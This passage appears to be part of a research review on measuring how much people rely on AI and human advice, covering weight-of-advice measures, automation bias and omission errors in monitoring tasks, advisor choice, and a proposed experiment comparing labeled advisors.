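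In the group that answered first, a correct answer became incorrect after misleading advice in 10.3% of cases. Yan could not calculate this figure for the other group, because nobody knows what they would have answered without the recommendation. The gap of 21 percentage points in full reproduction suggests that asking for a first answer itself reduces reliance. If so, a judge-advisor experiment partly prevents the behavior that automation bias researchers want to measure. Only the group that read the recommendation first got a reminder to reread the scenario before their final answer, but the reminder should have helped them if it had any effect.

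The order of advice and judgment had a different effect in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In the last of three experiments, 86 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI system's predictions were right for 92.5% of the pairs. In one block of trials, participants saw the prediction with the photographs. In another, they decided first and saw the prediction only if it differed from their answer.

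When the prediction was wrong, participants' final answers agreed with it about 28% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 38% of the time if they decided first. In roughly two-thirds of the latter cases, they had made the same mistake unaided, so the prediction never appeared and nothing prompted them to look again. Deciding first helped when the prediction was right, and overall accuracy was about the same in both blocks.

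These figures also show why it is useful to record a first answer. Before seeing any prediction, participants made the same mistake as the AI system on about 26% of the pairs it got wrong. When the prediction appeared immediately, they agreed with it on 28% of those pairs, so most of that agreement was probably coincidence. A simple count of accepted wrong advice would have included all of it as over-reliance. The weight of advice has the opposite fault, because it leaves out cases where the first answer already matches the advice.

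*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and Chen, reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which seeing an AI system's opinion first did no obvious harm. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave the first opinion, 82% when it gave the second and 75% when clinicians used traditional resources. Both AI groups also received a synthesis of the two opinions, which may have drawn attention to disagreements. The order probably matters most when bad advice is common and persuasive, as it was in Yan's experiment.

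These three experiments used only machine advice, so they can't show whether advice that comes first influences people more when it is from a machine than when it is from a colleague. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In that study, 278 people read an Amazon product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

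This looks like a difference in kind, because order affected reliance on the machine source but not on the human one. However, the two sources also differed in content. Reviews include individual experiences that a summary leaves out, so they are still informative to someone who has read the summary, but the summary adds little for someone who has read the reviews. Order might well have had the same effect on reliance on a summary written by a person.

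Researchers can estimate the weight of advice even when the advice comes first by using a comparison group that gets none. Suppose people who see a photograph without advice guess 150 pounds on average, and people who see advice of 163 pounds from the start guess 158. The advice has moved the average 8 of the 13 pounds between 150 and 163, which is a weight of 0.62. This group average doesn't show how far any one person moved, but random assignment makes it a fair way to compare two labels for the advice.

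Another solution is to collect the first estimate much earlier. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, and to repeat this two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. By then the experts were unlikely to remember their numbers, so the advice effectively came first, but the researchers still had an unaided estimate for every image. The AI system's estimates appeared to influence the final answers almost as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, and more so under time pressure. The researchers also found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert replaced a correct first assessment with an incorrect one that followed the AI system.

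The experiment is a useful model because it measured both traditions' behaviors in the same people, but the two-week gap creates a problem. Someone who looks at an image twice will often give two different answers without any advice. One measure that Rosbach and colleagues describe is:

normalized reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI system estimates 60%, and the expert ignores it. If the expert's second estimate is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, the measure gives 0.25 or 0.50, for an average of 0.375. The ordinary weight of advice gives −0.5 or 0.5, which correctly average to zero.

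In a regression, the effect of an expert's second look can also appear as reliance on the AI system. An accurate AI system's number and the expert's second estimate both track the true percentage, so they will tend to agree even if the expert never looks at the AI system's number. A group that estimated twice without AI would show how much of the apparent influence, and of the 7%, comes from ordinary inconsistency between an expert's own estimates.

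### Silence and unchecked information

An omission error involves no number to move toward, so weight of advice can't measure it, even with a different first estimate or a comparison group for estimates. The standard evidence on such errors comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Half of the 80 students in the study's simulated cockpit had a monitoring aid, and the other half had only their instruments. Across eight trials of just over eight minutes each, 100 events occurred, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

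Skitka's report to NASA gives the averages:

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, while a response to an ordinary event had to be correct. This may be why students without the aid missed so few of the six events but did less well on the 88.)

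Aviation Today (2000) reported the errors as a warning about automated cockpits, but left out the last row. With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. They were therefore better off with it overall, unless a missed event matters much more than an ordinary one, as it might in an aircraft.

If a program's silence is treated as advice that nothing is wrong, its weight would measure what an operator believes, but an omission error depends on whether she looks at the gauge. Suppose a fault occurs in 10% of intervals, and the program detects 94% of faults and never gives a false alarm. The chance of a fault in an interval without an alert is then about 0.7%. An operator who believes this gives the silence exactly the right weight, but whether she should look at the gauge also depends on how much effort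 that takes and how bad a missed fault would be.

Skitka's next experiment suggests that following bad advice and failing to monitor are separate problems. She gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. Those who learned about both types of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training, but the number of events they missed did not differ significantly. A measure of how far people follow advice would have shown the improvement but not the continued failures to monitor.

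Some of the explanations that Aviation Today reports from Skitka and colleagues suggest that a human assistant who stayed silent would cause as many misses as the aid did. One is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Another is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share. Psychologists first studied these effects in groups of people. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both types. If people become careless with a computer because they treat it as a teammate, they should become careless with a human teammate too.

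There is some evidence that human company has this effect. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched for brief flashes on a computer screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. But her own students missed about as many unannounced events with a co-pilot as without one, although a second person watching should have helped.

Neither experiment compared the aid with a person doing the same job, and such comparisons seem to be scarce. The monitoring aid's large effect could simply be what happens when people get help that is nearly always reliable, whether from a machine or a person.

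### Choosing an advisor and using its advice

People also rely on an advisor when they choose whom to ask or hand over a decision entirely. Logg and colleagues studied this with 403 people who had to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Before making an estimate or seeing any information about the state, participants chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

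The weight of advice can't describe the choice between oneself and an algorithm, because people don't receive advice from themselves, so Logg and colleagues dropped it for this experiment. Two-thirds of participants gave the algorithm full control, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always favor their own judgment. People may find it easier to give up an estimate they haven't made yet. The description of the algorithm may also have encouraged this choice, because participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, while the human alternative was just another participant.

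A choice can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose everyone would ideally give the algorithm a weight of 0.55 and their own estimate 0.45. If they have to pick one, they will all pick the algorithm, but if the weight they prefer for the algorithm falls to 0.45, none of them will. The 66% could therefore reflect strong confidence in the algorithm or only a slight preference for it.

When Logg and colleagues repeated their photograph experiment, 52 people chose an advisor after their first guess. Three-quarters chose the algorithm over another participant. They gave its advice an average weight of 0.52, and those who chose the person gave that person's advice 0.41. Logg and colleagues describe this as similar reliance, but only 13 people chose the person. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.14 to 0.36, so the difference could be zero or larger than the 0.15 they found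 when they assigned the advisors. The experiment does show that being able to choose the algorithm hardly changed how much weight people gave its advice, since those who had no choice gave it 0.50.

People's preferences for human or algorithmic advice seem to have little effect on how they use it in forecasting. Himmelstein and Budescu found that people preferred human advice about politics, algorithmic advice about economics, and a combination of the two when it was available, but they found no effect of these preferences on the use of advice. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor was compared with them.

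In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation*, having people request the advice did not change this, and offering combined human and algorithmic advice did not improve accuracy. But charging for advice led participants to request it more selectively, and the advice they did request improved their accuracy more.

An average weight leaves out these decisions about whether to ask. Suppose a manager gives any advice she receives a weight of 0.4, but consults a program on 60% of her forecasts and a colleague on 30%. The weights are equal, but the program influences twice as many of her forecasts. In one of Kokje and colleagues' other experiments, participants could press a key to see the AI system's prediction, and did so on only 26.5% of trials. They agreed with predictions they had requested more often than with predictions that appeared automatically. Measuring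 only the trials with requested predictions would overstate the system's influence.

The choice of measure may even reverse a conclusion about learning. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, started from two sets of earlier results. When people forecast from a list of facts about each case, they preferred algorithms before they got feedback about outcomes, but human judgment afterwards. When people forecast the next value in a series, such as monthly sales, the pattern was the opposite. But researchers had measured choices between sources in the first task and the use of advice in the second. When Harvey and De Baets measured choices in the second task too, the difference disappeared.

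Some of the disagreement about how people respond to algorithms that make mistakes could arise because Dietvorst and colleagues measured choices while Leffrang and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes may leave people less willing to let it decide but still willing to use its advice.

People's opinions of an advisor are an even weaker guide to how they act on its advice. In the donation experiment of *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated the language model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by at least 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 out of a possible £97 after advice from the language model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice. The interval for the difference between the two advisors (language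 model minus person) is about −£8 to £3, so a modest effect is possible.

The chats also show that everyday advice often gives no number from which to calculate a weight. Only a third of the human advisors suggested an amount, while the language model did so in 64% of its conversations. The language model affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, and human advisors did so in 47%. Someone who gives £20 as planned because a chatbot approved of the plan has in a sense relied on it without changing the amount.

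People can also rate human advice more highly than AI advice without relying on it more. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it had an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. Aviation Today describes pilots in a flight simulator who said that an engine-fire message alone was not enough reason to shut down an engine, although nearly all of them had just shut one down after a false message. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for any measure of behavior, including the weight of advice.

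### What a continuous weight adds

Despite these gaps, replacing the weight of advice with a count of accepted recommendations would be a mistake. Logg and colleagues argue that a continuous measure is more sensitive than a choice, and a rough calculation supports them. Their first experiment would need about 90 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the labels (0.45 against 0.30). If people could only accept or reject the advice, and 45% accepted it under one label and 30% under the other, it would need about 160 per label.

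A yes-or-no measure also misses shifts in confidence that don't change the decision. Mishra and colleagues counted people as following the AI system if their verdict on a used car matched the system's. Someone who became much less sure that a car was overpriced but kept the same verdict would count the same as someone the advice didn't affect. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) also had participants make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, but reduced this problem by asking for their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. Confidence ratings also capture some of the effect of advice that agrees with a person's initial judgment.

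A continuous weight can also show how a small difference in reliance leads to a large difference in action. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 20% chance of an engine fire and will shut the engine down if the chance rises above 50%. A warning then indicates that a fire is certain. If the pilot gives the warning a weight of 0.35, the estimate rises to 48% and the engine keeps running. With a weight of 0.40, it rises to 52% and the pilot shuts the engine down. If those weights came from warnings with different labels, counting only shutdowns could suggest that the pilot obeyed one warning and ignored the other, even though the pilot relied on them almost equally.

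These are good reasons to use weights wherever people can give a number. They don't answer the objection about monitoring, because a more precise measure of how people use advice still doesn't show whether they check the instruments.

### One experiment for both kinds of reliance

Researchers could measure all these behaviors under the same two labels. Suppose participants run a simulated water plant with help from either "a colleague in the control room" or "a monitoring program". Both groups would get the same messages at the same times. Researchers could record a real person's messages and have a program replay them, so that both descriptions are true. All participants would read the same record of their advisor's accuracy, then say how accurate they expected the advisor to be.

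In one part, participants would estimate how long each tank will take to fill, see the advisor's estimate and then give a final one, so that an ordinary weight of advice can be calculated. Some of the advice should be wrong in a way that participants could notice by glancing at the inflow gauge. For other tanks, participants would see the advice from the start, and a comparison group would have no advisor. This would show whether giving advice early increases reliance on the program more than reliance on the colleague.

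The monitoring part would follow Skitka's procedure. The advisor would announce most faults, miss a few and give a few false alerts. A group without an advisor would watch for the same faults. Each gauge would stay covered until the participant pressed a key, so the computer could record who checked before acting on an alert and how often people looked when there was no alert. Covering the gauges makes checking harder than in most control rooms, which would probably increase errors under both labels. But it would distinguish participants who checked an alert from those who obeyed it without checking, which neither a weight of 1 nor a commission error can do.

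Finally, participants would choose an advisor for another round and decide when to pay a small fee for its advice. This step must come last because letting them choose earlier would spoil the comparison between randomly assigned advisors.

The monitoring part would need the most people. Judging by the spread of misses in Skitka's first experiment, about 140 participants per label would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a miss out of six. Testing whether the label matters more when advice comes first would need an even larger sample.

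The most informative result would be a difference in checking between participants who expected the same accuracy from their advisors and gave the advice equal weight. If those advised by the program uncovered the gauges less often and missed more faults than those advised by the colleague, the label would reduce vigilance, an effect no judge-advisor experiment could detect. If both groups checked equally often, the weight of advice would be a better guide to automation bias than its critics suppose.
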